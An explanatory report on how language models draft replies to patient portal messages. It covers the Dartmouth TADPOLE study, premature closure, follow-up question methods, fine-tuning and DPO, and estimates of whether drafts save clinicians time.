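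A majority vote, as in the MIT benchmark, reduces the influence of one physician's habits but not of habits that most physicians share. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found evidence of such a shared habit by using a different standard. In an earlier survey, 137 primary care physicians had chosen which preventive services to discuss with two fictional patients, and the researchers who ran it had estimated how many years of life each service would add. Avnat and colleagues gave the survey to seven models, which they instructed to answer as physicians would have in 2017.

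The models ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. Physicians already gave advice on diet, exercise and weight too little priority for its benefits, and the models gave it even less. In short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to bring up these topics, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Scoring the models by their agreement with physicians would have hidden much of this problem, because physicians neglected the advice too.

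Yet several models' choices would add more years of life per service than the physicians' choices would. Avnat and colleagues attribute this partly to the models choosing fewer services. Whether models are more selective than physicians evidently depends on the task, and models can recommend too many blood tests while giving too little advice about exercise.

Expert panels and guidelines are better standards, but they have biases too. Specialists mostly see patients whose problems were serious enough for a referral, so they may favour more investigation than a typical primary care patient needs. Guidelines describe the care that usually helps people with a condition, but a physician may know that a patient had a recommended test last month or does not want it. Even a test that follows a guideline can find a harmless condition.

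### Outcome data that could settle the question

A health system could learn whether its physicians do too little by running an AI system on records of past visits. Researchers would pick out the patients for whom the AI recommended a test and the physician did not, then check their later records. If many of them turned out to have a disease that the test would have found, the physicians had missed something. Researchers would need to follow each patient's records over time, which they cannot do with de-identified sample notes.

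It would not measure overdiagnosis, because nobody would know what the tests would have found in the patients who stayed well. Testing everyone could provide some of that information. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The researchers compared the original and final plans with the judgement of physicians who saw the same patients, and with laboratory tests for common conditions. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Laboratory results can show whether patients who received a drug had the condition it treats, but not whether the condition would ever have caused harm.

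Finding out whether the extra tests help patients would take a randomised trial with long follow-up. Suppose 10,000 patients get all the tests an AI system recommends and another 10,000 get only those their physicians order. After some years, doctors have diagnosed a thyroid disease in 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second. If the first group has fewer complications or deaths from the disease, the extra tests helped. If both groups have the same number, most of the 100 extra diagnoses were probably overdiagnoses. The researchers would have to wait long enough for slow-growing disease to cause symptoms in the second group, because stopping early would make ordinary early detection look like overdiagnosis. They would also need to record the side effects and costs of every treatment that followed.

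## Why drafts answer instead of asking questions

Dartmouth's example of a poor draft shows how much a missing question can matter. A woman had constant nausea, and the draft suggested a change of diet while she adjusted to her acid reflux drug. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

The reflux drug is an obvious possible cause, because it appears in the chart summary and such drugs can cause nausea. Pregnancy would also explain the nausea, but a chart cannot show a pregnancy the patient has not yet discovered. If the draft attributes the nausea to the drug and bases its advice on that, the patient may change her diet and wait without anyone checking whether she is pregnant.

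Doctors call this error premature closure, settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on 861 HealthBench questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. When a question lacked necessary details but contained no sign of danger, the models answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When an incomplete question hinted at an emergency, they did so in 5% to 36% of cases. Language models did the grading, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. The models responded to signs of danger much better than to missing information, and a message about nausea contains few signs of danger.

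*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found a similar pattern in psychiatry. It gave models the facts of each case in stages and compared when the models made a diagnosis with when experts considered the information sufficient. Most of the diagnoses came too early unless the instructions allowed the models to hold back.

### How often clinicians ask

Averaged over the three test sets, 2% of the local models' zero-shot drafts included a question about symptoms and 5% included one about medication, compared with 36% and 30% of clinicians' replies. But in the figures from Seegmiller and colleagues, the clinicians' averages depend heavily on the synthetic set.

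| Clinicians' replies | Symptom questions | Medication questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time set | 5% | 2% |
| Ideal set | 23% | 9% |
| Synthetic set | 79% | 79% |
| Average of the three sets | 36% | 30% |

The form's boxes for questions probably raised the rates of asking questions in the synthetic set. They cannot fully explain those rates, because the nurses who wrote the ideal set used the same form and asked questions far less often.

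The messages probably matter more. The published synthetic messages describe vague complaints, such as weakness or itchy eyes, while real patients also write about refills, appointments and test results. Three clinicians answered 40 of the synthetic messages. For every message, at least one asked about symptoms, and for 53% all three did, so the high rate does not come only from one physician's habits.

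Clinicians who asked few questions in their replies may still have needed more facts. They may have phoned the patient, booked a visit or been in a hurry. In *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) found an average of 3.4 questions in real replies in which clinicians had asked about symptoms. The clinicians they paid to write questions for synthetic messages averaged 9.3. The researchers suggest that the paid clinicians had more time and knew that others would study their work. They had also told these clinicians to write 3 to 10 questions per message.

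These figures support only part of the claim that doctors ask and AI does not. The local models rarely asked about symptoms, even where clinicians with ample time often did. They asked in an average of 2% of drafts. Each test set counts equally in that average, so the rate in any one set cannot have been more than about 7%, compared with 79% for clinicians in the synthetic set and 23% in the ideal set. But clinicians rarely asked in the replies they actually sent, so the study does not show that doctors normally ask questions through the portal.

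NEPM's claim that all six models failed to ask key questions is too broad. Claude's zero-shot theme score for symptom questions was 0.49, which required asking such questions in at least about 25 of the 100 drafts. Gemini scored 0.16, which it could have reached by asking them in as few as 7 drafts.

### What a prompt can change

The thematic prompt made the frontier models ask many more questions. It lists questions about symptoms and medications among the things a good reply may contain. The table gives the models' theme scores on the synthetic set.

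| Model | Symptom questions, zero-shot | Symptom questions, thematic | Medication questions, zero-shot | Medication questions, thematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The models could evidently ask about symptoms but often didn't by default. A model that always asked about them would score 0.88, so Claude's 0.87 doesn't show that it could tell when a question was needed. Even GPT-OSS, which scored highest on medication questions, must still have left them out of more than half of its drafts.

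The prompt also raised the share of the local models' drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%. The models' theme score for symptom questions rose from 0.17 to 0.72 on the synthetic set and from 0.05 to 0.45 on the ideal set, but only from 0.12 to 0.13 on the real-time set. Clinicians seldom asked questions in the real-time replies, so most of the added questions would count as text to delete.

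The local models still offered a medical assessment in nearly every draft, so they mostly added questions to their answers instead of asking first. A draft for the woman with nausea might have included a question about how long she had felt sick and still attributed her nausea to the reflux drug.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested whether an instruction could make models ask questions before giving advice in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In July 2026, they gave newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four cases, each starting with a short, vague message. Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, although 8 of the 12 also asked at least three relevant questions. With the instruction, all 12 first replies asked questions and none gave home-care advice. The test was small, with one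 run per case for each model.

The order of questions and advice matters because patients may not read to the end. Hua and colleagues give an example in which a patient told ChatGPT they were vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply listed possible causes, recommended fluids and bland food, and asked about other medical conditions only at the end. A patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin dose might stop reading before that question, and the real problem could be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The reply mentioned pregnancy only in a list of reasons to seek urgent care, which is little help to a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant.

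A more general instruction had less effect. When Handler and colleagues told their models to ask for clarification if context was missing, to express uncertainty and to refer urgent cases, premature answers on the HealthBench questions fell by 4 to 8 percentage points.

### Asking the right question

A draft can include several sensible questions but leave out the most important one. In the vomiting case used by Hua and colleagues, the decisive fact was that the patient took insulin for diabetes. Only one of the three models produced a first reply that included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines, and it did so only when given the instruction.

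This problem can't show up in the Dartmouth study's theme score, but it should show up in the content score, where the results look poor. With the thematic prompt, Gemini's drafts matched only about 7% of the clinicians' symptom questions.

That 7% is weak evidence, though. The local models got almost the same figure whether they asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts or in 26%, but a working measure of matching questions should rise when models ask more often. The paper also gives two figures for how often clinicians' questions matched one another's, 7% and 21%. The 7% for clinicians is probably a copying error, because its row repeats Gemini's results for all eight themes.

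Clinicians often ask different questions about the same message. When a patient wrote about feeling weak, one clinician asked 7 questions and another asked 12, but only about three overlapped. The first asked where the patient felt weak and whether they had checked their blood pressure, while the second asked about weight loss, blood in bowel movements and foods that made the symptoms worse. A model could therefore miss most of one clinician's questions and still ask useful ones.

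Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, tried to define good questions and train models to ask them. Under their method, ALFA, a good question is clear, focused, medically accurate and answerable by the patient, and it helps to separate possible diagnoses without steering the patient towards one. Asking the woman with nausea "Did this start because of your new drug?" would steer her in this way.

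The researchers collected follow-up questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. A language model wrote a better and a worse version of each question for each quality, such as clarity, and the researchers trained small models to prefer the better version. They tested the models by having them question a simulated patient, after which a separate program chose a diagnosis or other answer from a list. Across 302 cases, accuracy with an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 72.5% to 88.1%.

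Training the same model only to imitate people's questions, without the six qualities, produced most of that gain, raising accuracy to 85.1%. The qualities made more difference for a smaller model, which reached 79.0% by imitation and 87.7% with ALFA. Leaving out the rule against steering the patient hurt that model most. The simulated patient could give only facts already in the Reddit discussion, so asking something nobody had thought to ask there could not raise a model's score.

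*MedClarify* (2026) reports a similar benefit from asking questions tailored to each case. When a case was missing information, its system made about 48% fewer diagnostic errors than a model that answered immediately.

### Using possible diagnoses to find questions

Gatto and colleagues, from the same Dartmouth group, built a system called FollowupQ for portal messages. Because a portal exchange is slow, it produces all its questions at once, using several "agents", which are separate prompts to a language model:

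1. Two agents look for relevant facts in the patient's history and medication list, then write questions about them.
2. Other agents list harmless and serious conditions that could explain the message, and write three questions to confirm or rule out each one.
3. A further group asks about unclear wording, symptoms, timing and anything the patient has already tried.
4. If needed, a filter removes duplicates and keeps the most important questions.

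FollowupQ therefore guesses at the diagnosis, as the draft for the woman with nausea did, but it uses several guesses to choose its questions instead of turning one into advice. The questions meant to rule out serious conditions contributed most to its results.

The researchers measured the share of a clinician's questions that FollowupQ's questions also covered. On 150 real messages, FollowupQ covered 62% on average with the Llama model, compared with 40% when the researchers simply asked the same model for 40 questions. FollowupQ covered all of the clinician's questions in 34% of cases, compared with 15% for the simpler prompt. The researchers conclude that clinicians would need to send 34% fewer requests for clarification if patients answered every question.

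The 34% reduction applies only to the messages the researchers selected, which clinicians had answered with questions about symptoms. If clinicians ask such questions as rarely across the whole inbox as they did in the real-time set, removing a third of these questions would affect fewer than 2 in 100 replies.

The improvement would also take more of patients' time, because FollowupQ generated an average of 36 questions per message, about ten times as many as the clinicians had asked. The scoring did not penalize extra questions. Removing duplicates left 22 questions and lowered coverage to 57%. Keeping only ten lowered it to 42%, not far above the 35% that a plain prompt achieved with 11 questions. Gatto and colleagues attribute the drop to clinicians' differing preferences. Preum told NEPM that training models to generate good follow-up questions is not easy, and that their questions are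 probably still worse than clinicians'.

### Asking before the clinician reads the message

A question in a clinician's reply adds another round to the exchange. For example, a patient might write on Monday morning, receive a question that evening, answer it on Tuesday, and get advice on Tuesday night. The patient has waited an extra day, and the clinician has had to read the case twice.

PortalPal, the Dartmouth group's wider project, is meant to avoid this delay by asking questions as soon as the patient has drafted a message. According to Dartmouth's *AI Helps Streamline Patient Portal Messages* (2025), it would also sort incoming messages by urgency. The system could repeat the patient's answers back for confirmation and flag less urgent messages left unopened for too long. A clinician would still see and answer every message. The project began in a 2021 university course and was still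 under development in July 2026.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has started using a similar tool, which grew out of a study by Liu, Wright and colleagues (2024), *Using large language model to guide patients*. In that study, an adapted model's questions were about as clear and concise as the care team's and more useful, according to the medical center's *AI could help patients ask better questions of their care teams* (2024). GPT-4's questions were more complete but less clear.

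Vanderbilt University Medical Center began introducing the tool at one primary care clinic on April 1, 2026. The tool asks patients a few questions based on the hospital's guidelines for sorting cases, then drafts a fuller message for them to edit. It gives no medical advice. Patients can stop answering at any point or send their original message. This limits the burden on them, but some messages will still lack details. The hospital is tracking whether patients get answers sooner.

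In a live conversation, each answer can shape the next question. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient had a text chat with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a medical history and summarized it for the patient to correct, and only then presented possible diagnoses. Its list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

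Google built AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro without further medical training. In the Dartmouth study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest zero-shot score for symptom questions among the frontier models, but it could write only one reply.

Although AMIE took a history, evaluators who did not know who had written each treatment plan rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The patients were also a selected group, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded patients with known pregnancies. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well AMIE would handle patients who are known to be pregnant. A physician also watched every chat.

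*Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* notes that some providers try to diagnose and plan treatment through patient portal messages, while others prefer a visit. If a visit is likely anyway, a long list of questions may only make the patient answer them twice.

A reply can also combine a question with limited advice. Hua and colleagues accept that some guidance may be reasonable before the patient answers, provided it does not offer false reassurance or delay care. A reply to the woman with nausea could include a question about pregnancy and a list of symptoms that need same-day attention, without attributing her nausea to the reflux drug.

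## Training models to reply more like clinicians

Listing the themes in the prompt made the local models ask more questions, but they still gave a medical opinion in nearly every draft. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore showed these models past replies, trained them on past replies, and finally trained them on pairs of better and worse replies. Training removed most of the excess medical opinion, but the content scores stayed low. On replies that clinicians had actually sent, training on pairs did slightly worse than ordinary training.

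### A list of themes and five past exchanges

With the thematic prompt, the local models' average edit-F1 for content fell by 0.01 on each of the three test sets. Among the frontier models, GPT-OSS's score rose from 0.05 to 0.09 and Gemini's from 0.23 to 0.26, but Claude's fell from 0.25 to 0.22. The paper's text reports that the prompt improved all three frontier models, which is true only of their theme scores.

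The next method, retrieval-augmented generation, adds examples to the prompt. A small program converts every message and chart summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new message arrives, the program finds the five closest exchanges among the 144,000 in the training data. The model receives those five messages and the clinicians' replies before it writes its own reply.

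Retrieval raised the content score from 0.10 to 0.13 on the ideal set, from 0.16 to 0.18 on the synthetic set and from 0.10 to 0.14 on the real-time set. It had much less effect on the kinds of things the drafts included. They still contained medical assessment in 79% of cases, planning in 65% and questions about symptoms in only 1%.

Replies to other messages can show a model how long a reply should be and how the clinic books appointments, but they rarely supply a missing fact about the patient. In the Mayo Clinic system described in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, one model retrieves information from the patient's records and a second uses it to write the reply. For each extra point of difficulty that clinicians gave a message, their completeness rating fell by about 0.26 points for Epic's drafts and by less than 0.05 for Mayo's. The Dartmouth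 researchers did not try this kind of retrieval.

### Fine-tuning on 144,000 replies

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the instruction, the chart summary and the patient's message, then adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the clinician's actual reply more probable. The researchers went through the 144,000 exchanges once, four at a time, which makes about 36,000 adjustments. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set added to them, and they needed only one graphics card.

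Medical assessment fell from 89% of drafts to 23%, and planning from 82% to 26%. Symptom questions stayed at 2%. The 2% may be too low, because the fine-tuned models' theme score for symptom questions on the synthetic set was 0.38, which is possible only if at least 18 of the 100 drafts contained such questions. Even 18% would be far below the physician's 79%.

The pattern makes sense if the models learned how clinicians reply on an ordinary day. The real-time set comes from the same portal as the training replies, so it gives a good idea of what the models were trained on.

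| Theme | Clinicians' real-time replies | Fine-tuned models' drafts, averaged over the three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81% | 97% |
| Symptom questions | 5% | 2% |
| Medication questions | 2% | 2% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 23% |
| Medical planning | 27% | 26% |
| Logistics | 42% | 38% |
| Care coordination | 58% | 69% |
| Contingency planning | 3% | 2% |

Fine-tuning therefore corrected the models' tendency to offer opinions and plans, because clinicians offer fewer of them, but it could not teach the models to ask questions, which clinicians rarely do through the portal. More training data of the same kind would probably not lead the models to ask more.

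The fine-tuned models learned something about when clinicians give an opinion, as well as how often. If they had placed assessments at random in 23% of their drafts, their theme score for assessment on the real-time set would have been about 0.29, but they scored 0.42. The zero-shot models scored 0.57, and Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that unadapted models produce assessments "more successfully". However, a model that offered an assessment in every draft would score 0.55 on this set.

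An earlier project also fine-tuned a Llama model on local replies. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, experts found the model's short replies more typical of primary care physicians than ChatGPT's, which they described as robot-like. They still rated ChatGPT's replies highest on average. A model that sounds like the local doctors may not write the drafts that doctors rate highest.

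Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make things up. A clinician who writes that a patient's iron levels look normal has seen the test result, but the chart summaries in the Dartmouth study had no section for laboratory values. Training on such a reply rewards the model for stating a result that is missing from its input.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied this problem with other medical documents. They examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 patient visits, and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. They then fine-tuned three small models to write hospital discharge summaries, using simulated edits based on clinicians' own summaries. The trained models covered more of what clinicians had included, but their factual accuracy fell, in the largest drop from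 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

When Jeong and colleagues removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. The researchers also saw similar losses in accuracy after training on the clinicians' own summaries, which is closer to what the Dartmouth team did. The Dartmouth team did not check the fine-tuned drafts for invented facts, and edit-F1 would not measure those separately.

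### How TADPOLE makes better and worse replies

TADPOLE stands for Thematic Agentic Direct Preference Optimization for Learning Enhancement. It starts from the fine-tuned model and trains it to include more of the eight themes:

1. The fine-tuned model writes a base reply to each of 8,000 messages from the training data.
2. The researchers use 1,000 of these replies for each theme.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrites each base reply twice. One version adds content on the chosen theme, and the other removes it.
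4. The researchers pair two versions of each reply and mark one as preferred, which gives 8,000 pairs.
5. They train the fine-tuned model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

As an invented example, suppose a patient writes about stomach pain and the theme is symptom questions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Base | I'm sorry your stomach has been bothering you. How long has this been going on? Please call the office to book a visit. |
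| Theme added (preferred) | I'm sorry your stomach has been bothering you. How long has this been going on? Does it get worse after you eat, and have you had a fever? Please call the office to book a visit. |
| Theme removed (rejected) | I'm sorry your stomach has been bothering you. Please call the office to book a visit. |

The preferred and rejected replies differ only in their questions, so the training focuses on the questions and doesn't change the rest of the reply.

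The researchers also tried pairing the added version with the base reply, pairing the base reply with the removed version, and mixing all three kinds of pair. On the ideal set, added-versus-removed pairs and the mixture both scored 0.14 for content, while the other two scored 0.10 and 0.12. The researchers chose added-versus-removed pairs for their main results. Because they used a test set to make this choice, TADPOLE's results on that set may be slightly inflated.

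TADPOLE's use of pairs comes from ALFA, the method that Li and colleagues used to train models to ask better questions. They had a language model check that each pair differed in the intended way, and they discarded 13.9% of the pairs. The Dartmouth team doesn't describe a check like this.

No clinician ranked the pairs either. In each pair, the preferred reply is the one with more of a given theme, and two of the eight themes are medical assessment and medical planning. A quarter of the pairs therefore trained the models to add the kind of content that fine-tuning had just reduced. None of the pairs showed the models when to leave a theme out.

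### Direct preference optimization

Developers have often trained chatbots on people's preferences in two stages. They first train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. Without the reward model, training is simpler to run and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

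DPO adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −average of log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

- x is the input, which here means the instruction, chart summary and patient's message.
- y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after input x.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, in this case the fine-tuned model before DPO.
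- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model must stay to the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- The average runs over all the pairs.

Each ratio measures how much more or less probable a reply has become since DPO began. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

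The formula comes from the two-stage method. That method assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the two replies. It then looks for the model that earns the highest reward without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the known solution to this problem to write the reward in terms of the model itself:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

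Z(x) is very hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the input, so it is the same for both replies in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression inside σ in the loss.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then makes the reply with the extra questions four times as probable as before and the reply without them half as probable, the difference between the two logarithms is 2.08. The loss falls only to 0.683 with β at 0.01, the value in the Dartmouth study, but would fall to 0.595 with β at 0.1. With a small β, the model has to change a lot before the loss falls much, so training can take it far from the fine-tuned model.

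DPO has worked well on some other medical tasks. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared it with fine-tuning alone, using β values from 0.1 to 0.5. One task was to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message. A Llama model's F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.58 with fine-tuning and to 0.74 when DPO followed. On a simpler task with clear rules, DPO gave no further improvement. It also took two to four times as much computing time as fine-tuning.

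In that task, a physician had decided the correct answer, so the rejected answer was wrong. A rejected reply in TADPOLE only lacks some content, and a busy clinician might prefer it. The Dartmouth researchers also did not fine-tune a model on the improved replies alone. Li and colleagues made that comparison with their questions, and their eight-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% accuracy with fine-tuning and 88.1% with preference training on the same data. Much of TADPOLE's effect could likewise come from the text added to the improved replies, and less from pairing them with rejected ones.

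### What training changed

The first table shows how often drafts contained each kind of content. All figures are averages over the three test sets, and the models' figures are also averages over the three local models.

| | Medical assessment | Medical planning | Symptom questions | Medication questions | Contingency planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 34% | 19% | 36% | 30% | 22% |
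| Zero-shot | 89% | 82% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| Thematic prompt | 94% | 79% | 26% | 13% | 18% |
| Retrieval | 79% | 65% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning | 23% | 26% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| TADPOLE | 28% | 31% | 29% | 20% | 25% |

By this measure, TADPOLE came closest to the clinicians overall. It kept most of the reduction in assessment and planning and added questions and contingency plans. The edit-F1 scores are less encouraging.

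| | Content: ideal | Content: synthetic | Content: real-time | Themes: ideal | Themes: synthetic | Themes: real-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Thematic prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Retrieval | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

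Training raised precision, the share of the draft that a clinician could keep, but lowered recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered. On the ideal set, fine-tuning raised precision from 0.07 to 0.15 and lowered recall from 0.26 to 0.16. TADPOLE's precision was 0.13 and its recall was 0.18.

By these averages, a clinician who wants to send five sentences would get a zero-shot draft of about 19 and have to delete 17 and add nearly four. A fine-tuned draft would have about five sentences, with four or five to delete and four to add. Most of the reduction in editing therefore comes from having less unwanted text. Cutting sentences at random would have left precision at 0.07, so the trained models also chose better what to include.

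TADPOLE also asked its questions selectively. Its theme score for symptom questions on the synthetic set was 0.79, which is possible only if at least half of those drafts included such questions. Given its overall rate of 29%, no more than about a quarter of its replies to real messages can have included them. The synthetic messages are vaguer, so the models seem to have asked more often when there was more to find out. On the ideal set, TADPOLE scored 0.45 for symptom questions, while a model that always asked would have scored 0.37.

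TADPOLE was less successful with medical assessment. It scored 0.30 on the ideal set, about what it would have scored by including assessments in a random 28% of its drafts. Its drafts included assessments about as often as the nurses' replies did, but not noticeably in the same cases.

TADPOLE clearly beat plain fine-tuning only on the synthetic set, where one physician had written the reference replies and asked about symptoms in most of them. The two methods were nearly equal on the ideal set, and TADPOLE did slightly worse on the real-time set, scoring 0.14 against 0.15 for content and 0.59 against 0.62 for themes.

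Seegmiller and colleagues suspect that their themes suit hurried, highly varied replies less well. The table of theme rates supports this, since TADPOLE put contingency plans in a quarter of its drafts and clinicians in only 3% of the replies they sent. Whether the extra content is a fault depends on which replies should be the standard, since clinicians may not have had time to ask every question worth asking.

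The best small model, which a hospital could run itself, came close to the best frontier model. A Qwen3-8B model trained with TADPOLE scored 0.25 for content, compared with 0.26 for Gemini with the thematic prompt and 0.25 for Claude with no adaptation. But the Qwen score was the best single result from three models and four kinds of pairs, and it came from base-versus-removed pairs, which the researchers had not chosen for their main results. The average for TADPOLE on the synthetic set was 0.20.

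### Where the 33% and 26% come from

The 33% gain in accuracy and the 26% cut in editing came from different models and methods. Neither method adapted a model to an individual physician, although Dartmouth attributed both results to models adapted this way.

The paper's introduction gives the 33% as the improvement of theme-driven adaptation over zero-shot models. It does not show the calculation, but TADPOLE's content scores produce nearly the same figure. They rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on the ideal set, a gain of 40%, and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the synthetic set, a gain of 25%, which average to 32.5%. Each gain is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score measures how closely a draft matches a clinician's reply, not whether its medical content is accurate.

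The 26% is Gemini's content score with the thematic prompt, and it applies only to the 100 semi-synthetic messages. Gemini scored 23% without the list of themes, so adding the list raised the score by only 3 percentage points. On real messages, the trained local models averaged 14% or 15%.

Patient Care Online then credited both numbers to TADPOLE, which the researchers had applied only to the local models. The urgent-care journal JUCM described the second figure more accurately, as a 25% to 26% reduction in expected editing with the best-performing models. The researchers could not have trained Claude or Gemini this way on their own server, because DPO changes a model's parameters and the companies do not release them. Savage and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most leading commercial providers did not offer DPO as a service either. The researchers could in principle have trained GPT-OSS,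 but they tested it only with prompts.

NEPM reported that Sarah Preum had built a framework that makes models ask more personalised questions and diagnose less. If this framework is TADPOLE, the report is correct when models trained with it are compared with untrained ones. But the drop in diagnosis came from fine-tuning on clinicians' real replies. TADPOLE itself raised the share of drafts that included assessment from 23% to 28%, and the share that included planning from 26% to 31%.

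### Adapting a model to one clinician

Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting models to individual clinicians, but they trained on the pooled replies of all the clinicians who used the portal. Their real-time set could not have tested individual adaptation well, because its 300 replies came from 196 clinicians, fewer than two each on average.

The simplest approach would be to retrieve examples only from the clinician's past replies. A hospital could also train a separate LoRA add-on for each clinician, if each had written enough replies. Either way, the developers would have to decide which habits are worth copying.

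Jeong and colleagues tried to separate edits that would improve a document for any clinician from edits that reflect personal preference. Their program agreed with nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, and the nurse practitioners all agreed with each other on only 16. For two of the three models, removing the "personal" edits before training reduced the improvement in matching clinicians' content, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone. A portal model adapted to one clinician would face the same difficulty with questions to patients. If that clinician rarely asks questions because they lack time, the model would learn to leave them out.

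## Whether drafts save time, and which errors survive review

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how many sentences a clinician would add to or delete from a draft, but they did not time anyone. Dartmouth nevertheless announced the study under the headline *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* and reported that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing a reply. Dartmouth's article leaves the time spent on editing to future work. Shryock (2026) also writes, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, that the study found drafts "often create more editing work than they save".

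More hopeful accounts also lack measurements. *Writing patient messages with AI*, in Today's Hospitalist, reported that the researchers' training system could save physicians an hour or two a day, and that the researchers had found that short drafts save time. Both claims come from remarks by Burdick, one of the study's authors.

### What the content scores imply about time

Precision, the share of a draft that the clinician could keep, matters most for saving time because someone has to read and delete the rest. With the zero-shot prompt, the local models' precision was between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the test set. The frontier models' precision on the synthetic set was 0.03 for GPT-OSS, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

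Most of the difference between GPT-OSS and Claude comes from the length of their drafts. Dividing recall by precision suggests that GPT-OSS wrote about seven sentences for every sentence in the physician's reply, while Claude wrote about two.

Whether a draft saves time depends on three costs that the study did not measure: writing a sentence (W), deleting one (D) and reading one (R). For each sentence in the draft, the clinician spends R on reading it. A share P of the sentences, the precision, each save the clinician W, and the remaining share, 1 − P, each cost D. Sentences missing from the draft take the same time to write with or without it. The draft therefore saves time only if

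P × W > (1 − P) × D + R

At a precision of 0.20, writing a sentence must take longer than four deletions plus five readings.

Suppose a clinician takes 20 seconds to write a sentence, 3 to read one and 1 to delete one. The clinician wants to send 4 sentences and receives a draft of 10, of which 2 are usable. Writing the reply from scratch takes 80 seconds. Using the draft takes 78 seconds: 30 to read it, 8 to delete the unusable sentences and 40 to write the two missing ones. Edit-F1 for this draft is 0.29, but that 29% reduction in edits saves less than 3% of the time. If reading took 4 seconds per sentence, using the draft would take 88 seconds, which is 8 more than writing from scratch.

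The table applies the same reading and deleting speeds to the study's scores. The last column shows the writing speed below which a draft would save a clinician time.

| Draft | Test set | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Break-even writing time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, zero-shot | Synthetic | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 132 seconds |
| Local models, zero-shot | Real-time | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 66 seconds |
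| Local models, zero-shot | Ideal | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 56 seconds |
| Local models, zero-shot | Synthetic | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 32 seconds |
| Local models, fine-tuned | Real-time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 26 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 23 seconds |
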